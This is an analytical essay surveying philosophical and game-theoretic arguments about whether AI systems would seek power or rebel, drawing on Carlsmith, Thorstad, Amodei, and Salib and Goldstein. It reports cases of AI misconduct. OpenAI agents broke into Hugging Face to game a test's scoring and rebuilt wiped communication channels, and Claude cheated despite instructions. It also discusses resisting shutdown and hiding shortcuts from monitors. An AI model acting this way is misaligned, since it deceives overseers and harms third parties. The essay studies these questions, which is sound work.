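Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents with different goals would tend to seek power, but that it may not predict much, because people can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goal. For example, a seat on a company's board and control of a large research laboratory both give an agent power, but which is more useful depends on the goal. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That makes sense, since an agent that could have both the seat and the laboratory wouldn't need to choose.

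Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument. He thinks a system trained for a task would be more likely to want to do that task than any other particular thing. His results and the theorem can therefore show what some patterns of choice have in common, but not how likely a trained system is to seek power.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith made the fullest attempt to estimate that probability while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he broke the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

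| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
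| Some of those in use seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit all six premises. In May 2022, he added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

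Instrumental convergence matters most to the third and fourth premises. Carlsmith distinguishes misaligned behaviour in general from misaligned power-seeking. He imagines an AI system that should supply electricity to two towns but, in certain storms, supplies only one. People could be badly hurt, but the system is not trying to gain power, and engineers can repair it. It would be far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its planning, or resisted attempts to take it off the grid. Carlsmith hypothesises that a system which plans strategically in pursuit of a problematic goal will, by default, also seek power in some situations it could meet. He treats this as an empirical claim that could be false.

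He gave the third and fifth premises 40% each. On the third, he thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems before anyone used a system, and he wasn't sure how often systems would successfully pretend to be safe. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from the end of human control. A system that seeks power may also fail to get it, because it might need factories, laboratories or human help, and some of these are hard to hide. After a serious incident, governments could pass laws or agree on bans, as they have restricted some other technologies.

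But Carlsmith also gave reasons correction might fail. Safer systems might be slower or more expensive, which would put careful companies at a disadvantage. A system with long-term goals might also behave well for years after release because open defiance would not yet be worth the risk.

### Whether to multiply the estimates

Changing a few of these numbers changes the total a lot. Raising just the two 40% figures to 60% brings it to 11.6%. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

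Yudkowsky has criticised the method itself as the "multiple stage fallacy", and Carlsmith discusses several ways it could mislead. One is that people may fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. To judge the fifth premise, for instance, they have to picture a world in which AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage despite everyone's efforts, but they may keep thinking about the world they know. Adding premises can also lower the overall probability for no good reason. Someone who gives each premise 80% because they are reluctant to go higher will reach 41% after four premises and 26% after six. A catastrophe could also occur even if one of the premises is false, for example if scientists had no strong incentive to build a dangerous system but built one out of curiosity.

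Carlsmith tried to check for some of these problems by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, close to his first result. He doubted that this helped much, because he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also pointed out that a short argument can hide how many separate things have to happen.

The multiplication is correct if each probability takes account of the earlier premises. But nobody has a track record of judging things like this, so 5% and 10% are better read as one careful person's opinion than as measurements. Carlsmith himself cautioned that such specific pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and that his friends and colleagues already worried about AI.

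### How much power, and at what price

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if power would be useful to an AI system, the system may not pursue it, or may not pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

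Gallow also says that being a billionaire would help him, but that he won't try to become one because he values his time more than the money.

Carlsmith had anticipated this sort of objection. He agreed that few people try to start billion-dollar companies, but said that most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How much power people seek depends partly on how hard it is to get, and a very capable AI system might be able to get it easily.

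Gallow replies that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what an agent wants, so anyone who claims that a superintelligence could gain power with little sacrifice is already assuming something about its desires. That seems too strong, because a system that can do a year's work in an afternoon will have to give up less to get most things it might want. But the cheque example doesn't answer Thorstad, because crossing the street to collect the cheque harms nobody, unlike robbing the bank. To predict a catastrophe, pessimists need to show that a system would disempower billions of people when it could, not merely that it would accept free money.

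Thorstad points out that slight misalignment is not enough to make an AI system seek power over people. A system that valued people drinking green tea a little too much would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to take over the world. To do that, it would need to care much too little about the harm of disempowering people, or value something else enough to outweigh that harm.

In one of Russell's examples, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives tumours to every living person so that it can run medical trials. Thorstad doubts that modern training produces systems like that. He described a similar task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked whether it would infect everyone. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also thinks strange goals become less likely as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations.

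The GPT-4o exchange is good evidence that language models interpret instructions less literally than Russell's imaginary system does. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it could act, because a model may understand people's values without pursuing them. Thorstad's demand for a stronger argument still seems fair, since none of the goals in the game experiments involved disregarding people on anything close to the scale a takeover would require.

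Even sympathetic philosophers such as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept part of this. They compare AI systems with nation-states, which often seek power without wiping out all their competitors, perhaps because they value the welfare of people elsewhere at least modestly. Whether an AI system would do the same depends on what it values, so instrumental convergence can't settle the question without the earlier argument about training.

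### Whether a drive to dominate has to evolve

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador think people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Their Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, compares intelligence to horns or sharp claws. Intelligence helped our ancestors compete, they argue, but did not create the urge to compete. Living things have survival instincts because natural selection favoured ancestors that had them. AI systems did not evolve this way, so LeCun and Zador expect them to use their intelligence for whatever goals people set.

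The article supports this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The article links dominance more closely to testosterone than to intelligence.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI systems will want to rule because clever humans sometimes do. But in Bostrom's argument, the π system needs no survival instinct, only a goal, enough planning ability to see that being switched off would prevent it from reaching that goal, and a tendency to act on such reasoning. LeCun and Zador also assume that people will succeed in setting the goals, which goal misgeneralisation puts in doubt.

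Carlsmith thinks a related objection is stronger. Developers can try to train AI systems not to seek power, whereas natural selection had no such aim. If that training turns out to be fairly easy, AI systems' lack of an evolutionary history will matter after all, because developers won't have to overcome evolved instincts. He adds that some training methods do resemble evolution, such as those that make many AI systems compete with one another.

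### Whether extreme optimisation is necessary

Crawford (2023), who writes about technological progress, accepts that AI systems can cheat and mislead people but thinks the argument exaggerates what follows from this. Many human agents misbehave, such as politicians who take bribes and lawyers who overcharge their clients, but hardly any try to take over the world.

In his view, the theorem shows only that an agent is more likely to do well under a random reward function if it heads towards a larger set of possible outcomes, which adds little to the intuition that having options is good. The hub case suggests he is mostly right. The proof makes that intuition precise and shows which assumptions it needs, but it doesn't establish whether trained systems meet them.

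Crawford and Carlsmith also disagree about an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide and seek with movable boxes and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Over tens of millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in a room, the seekers learned to use ramps to get in, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. Carlsmith considers this a simple example of systems discovering that resources are useful. Crawford replies that the hiders left the ramps alone until the seekers started using them. He considers the experiment weak evidence, if any, that an agent with a harmless goal and no opponent would gather all the resources it could. But he admits that a cleverer agent might plan further ahead.

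Crawford thinks that a harmless goal becomes dangerous only under extreme pressure to optimise. Bostrom imagined a system whose only task is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count, because each check would make it slightly more confident. If nothing else were worth more to it, it would never stop. Crawford asks why anyone would build such a system. Customers don't need a machine that will spend heavily to become slightly more certain of a paperclip count, and companies want systems that can judge whether an expense is worthwhile.

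Some AI safety writers reply that a system which optimises only mildly might build another that optimises much harder, to avoid doing the work itself. Crawford regards this as one speculation on top of another.

A more practical reply is that an agent with a sense of value for money may still seek power. A firm that tells an agent to increase its profits has given it a goal with no natural stopping point, and control of a market or a regulator could be an excellent investment. Counting the cost to the firm would stop the agent from buying a star to protect a box of paperclips, but it wouldn't make the agent consider the harm to everyone else. Crawford partly allows for this, since he thinks developers should avoid giving advanced systems unlimited goals and should put resource limits on everything those systems do.

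In his July 2023 essay, Crawford found no strong theoretical or empirical basis for expecting AI systems to seek power. In one test he cited, early versions of GPT-4 were ineffective at acquiring resources, copying themselves or avoiding shutdown. That model is now far behind the best ones, so its failure is a poor guide to what agents can do today. In *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?*, an online discussion of the essay, a commenter complained that Crawford had started with compelling informal arguments and then demanded formal proof. The complaint has some force, because people often take precautions without proof that something will go wrong. But Crawford had also asked for experimental evidence, which is reasonable to want before deciding how likely power-seeking is.

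### Whether training can remove the tendency

Carlsmith considers several ways developers might prevent power-seeking even if a system's goals aren't quite right. One is to train the system not to consider plans that involve gaining unintended power. Few people consider murder when they have a problem with a colleague, and an AI system might never consider taking over the power grid. Carlsmith hopes this will be easy but calls it "a delicate dance", because the system would have to understand the world well enough to see that power would help, but consistently leave that fact out of its planning.

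Developers could also build systems that care only about the near future, which Grace argued would have less reason to gather resources. Carlsmith expects this to help, but he points out that companies and governments have long-term aims and will probably want AI systems to pursue them. Training on long tasks might also give systems longer-term goals that nobody intended.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that the most obvious approach, penalising power-seeking whenever it appears, could backfire. Gaining power often helps a system get results that developers reward, so penalising only the cases they notice could favour systems that seek power discreetly or when nobody is monitoring closely.

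The argument from instrumental convergence is fairly strong for a system that plans over long periods, has a goal that more resources would serve, places little weight on what happens to people, and can gain power with little effort or risk. If developers built such a system, it would be reckless to assume that it would leave people in charge. But neither the theorem nor Bostrom's informal argument shows that training produces such systems. Carlsmith's 40% estimate for the third premise was an educated guess made before current AI agents existed.

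Tests on real models can improve on that guess, but only if they distinguish unintended power-seeking from behavior that looks like it. An agent may refuse to stop because someone told it to finish the job at all costs, or because its training text contains many stories about machines that refuse. It may also take resources because the task requires them. Evidence for unintended power-seeking would be stronger if a model kept trying to gain or keep power across very different tasks without being instructed to, especially if it did so more often when nobody appeared to be watching.

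## The argument that AI systems could reject human authority for reasons of their own

An AI system that rebels rejects people's right to direct it, whereas one that gathers power only because power is useful doesn't object to human authority itself. A system might rebel because it had reasoned its way to a conclusion its makers would reject, or because human ownership frustrated its interests. These two reasons rest on different assumptions, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

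### Whether good reasoners agree about morality

Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI system would work out right and wrong for itself. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants, much as truths of arithmetic seem to, better reasoners should get more of them right and so come to agree. People who hold this view often point to slavery, which most societies once accepted and almost nobody now defends. They think people gradually recognized that slavery had always been wrong.

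Sceptics explain the agreement differently. People everywhere feel pain, love their children and depend on their neighbours, so they start from similar premises. Careful thought could lead them to similar conclusions even if a very different mind would not have to accept those conclusions. Sceptics can also point out that philosophers, who reason about ethics for a living, still disagree about whether it is right to kill one person to save five. Believers in moral truth can answer that ethics is hard and that self-interest distorts people's judgement.

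The behavior of language models can't settle whether AI systems could reject human authority for reasons of their own. A model that condemns cruelty may have learned to do so from human writing, so its agreement with humans isn't independent evidence.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis avoids the dispute because it defines intelligence as only skill at planning and finding means to ends. In a 2022 article in the journal *Ratio*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that this creates a problem for the standard case for existential risk from AI, which uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will become superintelligent and escape human control relies on general intelligence, of the kind people have, while the orthogonality thesis relies only on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving given goals. A generally intelligent agent could also ask whether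 its goals were worth pursuing.

If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. If it keeps one meaning, Müller and Cannon think at least one premise is false. They still accept that instrumentally intelligent AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that a superintelligence could surpass people at every kind of thinking yet never question its goals. But a system could be dangerous without having every human intellectual ability. The only abilities Carlsmith's six premises require are skill at powerful tasks, planning, and an understanding of how gaining power would affect the system's plans. An agent that examines its goals also has to judge them by some standard, and that standard may come from the goals it already has. For example, a father who asks whether he should go on loving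 his children will normally be guided by his love for them.

### Whether a moral truth would move a system to act

An AI system might discover a moral truth and do nothing about it. David Hume thought that reason alone never moves anyone to act, while Immanuel Kant thought that morality binds every rational being. Among philosophers today, internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motive to avoid it. Externalists hold that someone can sincerely make that judgement and have no such motive, and they cite psychopaths who can say which acts are wrong and commit them anyway. Internalists answer that such people are only repeating what others call wrong.

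Whether an AI system acts on its moral judgements depends partly on how it is engineered. A developer could build a system that predicts people's moral verdicts perfectly but uses the predictions only to avoid getting caught, or train one whose behaviour depends heavily on moral judgements, whichever philosophers are right about how such judgements motivate human beings.

Capable systems could be much safer, though, if they do converge on moral truth and act on it. If it really is wrong to kill people or to rule them without their consent, a system would recognize this even if its developers had trained it badly, and its own reasoning would correct their mistake.

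But the moral truth may not favour humans. People kill tens of billions of animals a year for food. If that is a terrible wrong, a system that recognised this and concluded that it had a duty to stop it would be in conflict with nearly every government and most families. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a defence computer takes control of the world to end war, an aim many viewers share. Believing in moral convergence therefore replaces the worry that AI will be wrong about morality with the worry that people are.

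The system might also be wrong. It could reason correctly from a false premise, and its developers would have great difficulty telling a moral discovery from a moral error, since both would look like disobedience from the outside.

Still, an AI system that reached a conclusion people didn't welcome might not rebel. To do so, it would also have to conclude that it was justified in overriding people. Most people who think eating meat is wrong, for example, don't seize farms. They try to persuade others, because they also have views about consent and legitimate authority.

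### Unstable characters and extreme conclusions

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a messier way that similar behaviour could arise in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He rejects the view that training AI systems to do as people ask prevents them from doing anything dangerous unprompted. He also rejects the view that training will inevitably make them seek power. He thinks people who hold this second view mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof, and that the argument wrongly assumes a model pursues a single narrow goal with total dedication.

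Amodei thinks models are more like a cast of characters. For example, in a story, Linda might ask her friend David for a job reference, and David might write a lukewarm one to protect his own ambitions. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what both of them want. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog therefore compares a pre-trained model to an author and calls the characters it can produce "personas". Amodei thinks post-training mostly selects from these characters and does less to create a new goal from scratch.

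A model could develop a bad character. Amodei suggests that stories about AI rebellions might shape a model's expectations about how it will behave. A model might also take moral ideas to an extreme and decide that exterminating humanity is justifiable because people eat animals. It might conclude that it is in a video game that it wins by eliminating every other player. Or it might develop a personality that people would call paranoid, violent or psychotic in a human. He says none of these is quite power-seeking, but a love of power could also be part of a model's character. Some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve.

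He denies that either power-seeking or misalignment more broadly is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but he calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening". He therefore rejects the claim that theory alone can show disaster to be likely, but leaves open what experiments might show.

Some readers accused Amodei of attacking a straw man. A commenter in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, an online discussion of the essay, called the accusation false and quoted Amodei's passage about single-minded goals. Both sides are partly right, because Amodei's description roughly fits Yudkowsky and Soares but not Carlsmith, who treated power-seeking as an empirical question.

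The persona account gives little guidance about which behaviour to expect, because almost any behaviour could come from some character. Amodei does give one example that the account helps explain. In an experiment using real training environments, Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat, but Claude cheated anyway. It then began behaving destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. After Anthropic changed the instructions to invite cheating in those environments, the destructive behaviour stopped. A theory that Claude simply wanted high scores would not predict this, because the new instructions changed what cheating implied about Claude's character but not the reward for cheating.

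A character that disappears when the conversation changes couldn't sustain a rebellion. Amodei replies that some strange behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and that models are becoming more coherent as they learn to do longer tasks. He also doubts that well-behaved systems could always keep badly behaved ones in check. Companies use similar training methods, and many products may come from a few underlying models, so the same fault could appear in many systems at once. That would make joint action, the fourth mark of a rebellion, much easier for AI systems than for human conspirators, who have to find and recruit one another.

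### The comparison with enslaved people

The robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* revolt because they resent their masters, and some people think real AI systems could revolt for the same reason. Companies want to own AI that can do everything a human worker can. If a system with abilities like ours also had a moral status like ours, owning it would be slavery. Paying it and giving it time off would remove much of the commercial reason for building it. Enslaved people have repeatedly revolted, most successfully in Haiti from 1791, so a system in the same position might revolt if it could.

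The comparison assumes that AI systems have interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. Enslaved people had bodies that could suffer, families that owners could break up, and a desire for freedom that slavery had not instilled. An AI system could have a goal without having any of these. Philosophers disagree about whether having interests requires consciousness, the capacity for pleasure and pain, or only desires, and scientists have several competing theories of consciousness. Given this disagreement, it would be a mistake to assume that an AI system has interests or to rule them out for future systems.

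Some researchers doubt that language models are agents. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) describes a view that ties agency to how living things maintain themselves. On this view, an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, have standards that come from what it needs to keep existing, and actively regulate its interactions with the world. Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions and conclude that current language models aren't agents. They may be right, but software that resisted deletion would be a problem for its owners whether or not it counted as an agent.

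Developers might also train a system to want to serve. In Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), a cow-like animal bred to want to be eaten comes to the table and recommends parts of its body. One diner is horrified, and another says this is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten. People are similarly divided over willing AI servants, and some think making a being that welcomes its own exploitation is even worse than enslaving an unwilling one. Even if they are right, that is a reason to blame the makers. It doesn't give the servant a motive to revolt, because being owned doesn't frustrate anything it wants.

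This answer works only if the training works. A system that has learned to sound willing but has other goals is in conflict with its owners, and its cheerful manner doesn't show otherwise.

A model's complaints are also poor evidence that it has a grievance. Language models learn from slave narratives, strike speeches and a century of robot fiction, so a model could play an aggrieved worker without being one. The same doubt applies to statements like the notes about not being subservient that OpenAI has reported from one of its models. But a model with access to real tools could harm people if it played the part thoroughly enough, even if it wasn't suffering.

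### A game in which attacking always pays

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) tries to explain how conflict could arise even if AI systems feel nothing. It considers systems that have goals at odds with people's, can anticipate what people will do, and are powerful enough to have some chance of beating humanity but not to be certain of it.

Under current law, a company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it at will. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company has good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The old system can't achieve its goals once replaced, so it has a reason to resist. The police and perhaps the army would side with the company, so the system also has a reason to treat everyone who might help the company as a threat. The company benefits from shutting the system down, but the rest of humanity shares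 the danger of retaliation.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, AIs and humans. Each can attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. An AI attack is anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. Each side has a reason to make its attack decisive, because a partly defeated opponent could strike back. In each cell of the table below, the AIs' payoff comes first.

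| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the result is the same for any payoffs in the same order.

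The order of the payoffs matters, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation. They assume that attacking first brings a large advantage. If attacking a peaceful opponent were so risky that it brought a payoff of only 2,500, each side would prefer peace whenever it expected peace from the other. Threatening the AIs with punishment wouldn't help in the original game, because they already expect to lose everything.

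### Why a right not to be switched off may fail

An obvious remedy is to forbid companies from deleting AI systems or changing their goals without consent. Salib and Goldstein model this as a transfer from humans to AIs, in which owners can still make the systems work for them but must treat the systems somewhat better. If the AIs obey, they now get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AIs do better by obeying than by starting an all-out fight, which would get them 1,000, and humans do better by exploiting the AIs than by leaving them alone, which would get humans 3,000.

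The result is peaceful but fragile. If humans stopped exploiting the AIs, the AIs would do best by attacking, because they would get 5,000 instead of 3,000.

Whether a transfer works also depends on the size of the prize for a one-sided attack. The AIs will fight unless the transfer exceeds 1,000, and humans won't want to stick to the arrangement unless they still have more than 3,000 after paying it. The prize must therefore be more than 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that if it is 3,999, no transfer works, though the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

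AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise of better treatment. Every improvement would require humans to give something up, so humans would be tempted to reverse it. People might also prefer to attack while they could still win if they expected AI systems to grow stronger.

### How contracts could change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and bring basic lawsuits for harm, as corporations can. They think political rights, such as the vote, are probably unnecessary. Giving an AI system these rights need not imply that it has feelings or moral responsibilities. Fourie distinguishes the power to act in law from moral agency, and points out that a newborn baby has legal rights but cannot make a contract. By contrast, an AI system with the rights Salib and Goldstein propose could make a contract whether or not anything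 could be good or bad for it.

Salib and Goldstein put their hopes in ordinary deals between people and AI systems, rather than in a contract not to destroy each other, which no court would remain to enforce after a breach. An AI system needs computing power, which people own, and people want vaccines, which the system might be able to invent. Without an enforceable contract, each side would do best by taking what the other provided and giving nothing back, so neither would trade. A court could remove that advantage by making the side that cheated pay damages.

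In the model, an honest trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000. But an attack ends the game, whereas trade can continue, and after 1,667 trades each side has 5,001.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

With contract rights, each side now does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, so peace becomes possible. But if it expects an attack, it still does best by attacking, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing.

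A short calculation shows how much trust this takes. Suppose each side chooses once between attacking and trading for good. Lasting peace is worth V to it, and it thinks the other side will trade with probability p. Trading is the better choice when

pV > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), or p > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

If peace is worth 5,001, each side must be 99.9% sure that the other won't attack. At 6,000, each must be more than 50% sure, and at 10,000 about 17% is enough. So the gains from trade need to be much larger than the prize for attacking. Salib and Goldstein expect those gains to become astronomical. They also think law helps people and AI systems coordinate by giving them shared expectations of what each will do.

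The gains also have to last. The 1,667 figure holds only if a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that if later trades are worth less, more of them would generally be needed. But in some cases no number of trades would be enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001, or 3,000, which is less than attacking is worth. A 1-in-1,000 chance after each trade that the whole arrangement collapses has the same effect. This is less of a problem if thousands of trades take place every day, because the value and the risk would then change very little from one trade to the next.

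Salib and Goldstein support the idea with evidence linking trade between people to peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This evidence makes the proposal more plausible, but the traders were all human, and none could copy themselves or do without the other side's labour.

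The model also treats humanity as a single player, which obscures who would lose money. Salib and Goldstein say that contracts benefit both sides. That may be true of humanity as a whole, but a company that now keeps everything its AI system earns would lose some of those earnings. Such a company might oppose the reform even if it made the public safer.

Trade would not satisfy every rebel system either. A system that wanted computing power could buy it, but one that had concluded that factory farming was an atrocity might refuse to tolerate it for money, just as abolitionists refused to tolerate slavery. At best, it might use its earnings to campaign peacefully.

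### Whether rights would last once AI systems are far stronger

The proposal is meant for AI systems roughly as powerful as people. Salib and Goldstein accept that much stronger systems might need nothing from people and face no danger in attacking them. But they think comparative advantage could put that point further away than it seems.

Suppose an AI system can spend an hour either doing research worth $1,000 or checking a warehouse, which would take a person all day. Although the system is better at both jobs, it gains by paying the person $200 to check the warehouse, because doing that job itself would mean giving up $1,000 of research. Salib and Goldstein compare this relationship to the one between larger fish and the cleaner fish that swim safely into their mouths to eat debris off their teeth.

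The principle is sound, but it shows only that trading with people is better for the system than leaving them alone, not that it's better than taking their land and electricity. It also doesn't guarantee that the $200 won't fall. The large fish needs the cleaner because it can't clean its own teeth, but the system may be able to run another copy of itself to do a person's work. If a copy costs $5 an hour to run, the system has no reason to pay a person more than $5 for work the copy could do in an hour.

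Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that once AI matches people at most mental work, it could surpass them very quickly by helping to build its successors. AI and people might then be roughly equal for only a short time.

Salib and Goldstein argue that contract rights survive shifts in the balance of power better than a right not to be switched off, because both sides gain from keeping them. But they acknowledge in a footnote that cooperation requires a game with no fixed final round. If both sides know which day is the last, trade on that day is worth only 3, too little to prevent an attack, so each will attack. Knowing this, each has a reason to attack the day before, and so on back to the start. Real rivals rarely know the date exactly, which weakens that reasoning. Yet an AI system that expected to need nobody in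 five years could still profit by trading honestly until then, and people who suspected this would have a reason to shut it down now.

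## The argument that AI agents obey and do not rebel

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face to find out how the test would score their work. Many headlines said the agents had gone rogue. Other people argued that the agents were obedient, because they broke in for a test result and never stopped working on the task OpenAI had set them. In their view, people who talk of rebellion misunderstand what AI agents are and distract others from what the companies running them did wrong.

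### Whether an agent must have ends of its own

Enrique Fernandez Macias, a researcher at the European Commission, makes the philosophical version of the argument. He defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals. His test is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests, and he thinks current AI agents fail it.

Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Can machines replace human workers?*, divides human work into two parts. The operational part consists of steps that someone can specify in advance. The agentic part includes interpreting a situation, exercising judgement and adapting, and he thinks machines can't take it over. His historical example is Taylorism, a management method that broke factory work into fixed steps. Managers typically had to take the judgement out of a job before a machine could do it. AI seems to have judgement, but he considers its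 agency simulated, because a system with real agency could refuse and resist as workers can.

In an essay for Social Europe, he applies this to the Hugging Face attack. At least 30% of the test's tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, yet the agents kept trying to complete them. He argues that real agents would have questioned such absurd tasks and probably refused them, and that if they had broken out, they would have done it to be free.

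People also carry out absurd orders, but Fernandez Macias answers that what matters is whether they could refuse. Someone who follows a cruel order has to overcome their own judgement, values or discomfort, which is why we hold them responsible. He thinks the OpenAI agents had none of these to overcome.

Two details seem to contradict his argument. Some agents ended their own runs to produce information for the others, and described this as a sacrifice. He replies that agent software routinely starts and stops copies of itself, and that these models' training had taught them to help one another. A few agents also refused to join the attack and called it unethical. He attributes this to chance, because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others.

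He is right that nothing in this behaviour requires an aim beyond the test. But it's hard to see how any system could meet his standard, because he takes compliance to show that it has no ends of its own and treats refusal as random. People are inconsistent too, and someone may hand in one lost wallet and keep the next. It would be fairer to count how often an agent refuses. If it refused to attack other companies in 95 runs out of 100, however researchers worded the task and even when refusing lowered its score, chance would be a poor explanation.

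Fernandez Macias could still say that the agent refused only because training made it refuse. That explains where the motive came from but doesn't remove it. A woman whose parents taught her to be honest is still honest, and hunger is real even though natural selection produced it. Nobody chooses their first values, so if a value has to originate inside an agent to count as its own, people don't have values of their own either. He might answer that adults can examine and reject what their parents taught them. That could be a real difference between people and current models, but probably one of degree.

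He also assumes that a real agent would want freedom. Bostrom's imaginary system that calculates digits of π would seek freedom only if that helped it calculate more digits.

Other writers define agency less strictly. One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* defines it as "the initiative to act" and treats the same attack as the most important evidence that AI no longer always waits for instructions. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) describes action as a way of learning, which would make agency part of how AI systems become more intelligent. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents Without Agency*, doubt that agency is purely a property of an individual. Much of this dispute is about the word "agency". Fernandez Macias and One Useful Thing largely agree about what the OpenAI agents did but disagree about whether to call it agency.

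### The harm a borrowed goal can do

Fernandez Macias doesn't find his conclusion reassuring. He compares the attack to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent system that destroys humanity because someone asked it to make as many paperclips as possible. He calls such a system an extremely dangerous instrument, and says it is becoming harder to contain real systems or even to make sure they understand their goals as people intend. Even if his argument is completely right, AI could still kill everyone. He thinks the argument mainly establishes that responsibility stays with the people who set the goals and run the systems.

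"Obey" is also a strange word for what happened. It can mean working towards an assigned goal or keeping to instructions, and the OpenAI agents did only the first. They had already found a way to produce correct answers by cheating. They then attacked Hugging Face on the assumption that a scorer would check how they had got those answers, although no such scorer existed. Few employers would call an accountant obedient if he forged receipts to make the books balance and then burgled the auditor's office to see what the auditor would look for, even though he was serving the goal he had been given.

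Fooling a scorer was an intermediate aim that nobody had given the agents. It was useful only for getting a good result, but it shaped much of what they did. Intermediate aims can also persist after they stop being useful. If hiding a shortcut often comes before a reward, training may strengthen the hiding along with the other behavior that led to the reward. A system could then keep hiding things in tasks where doing so gains it nothing, much as the agent in the chest game collected keys it couldn't use.

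The attack is weak evidence for this. According to Fernandez Macias, OpenAI wiped the agents' communication channels between training and testing, but the agents built new ones because training had reinforced the behaviour. The habit carried over from one set of tasks to another, but it was still useful in the second set, so nobody can tell whether the agents would have kept it up if it had not been useful.

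### Whether the fault lies in the engineering

In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager named David breaks into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game of Global Thermonuclear War. His parents make him turn the game off, but the computer keeps playing and tries to win with real missiles.

*The 'War Games' Problem*, a Homeland Security Newswire article by a scholar of technology law and ethics, argues that developers who don't specify what AI may not do shouldn't be surprised when it tries every option that might achieve its fixed objective. The article names this problem after the film and says computer scientists have known about it for decades. It therefore argues that headlines about rogue agents mislead readers by suggesting that the companies could have done little to stop the agents.

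Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who now works at the AI Now Institute, said in an interview the institute publicised that OpenAI had sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that could have fully prevented the attack.

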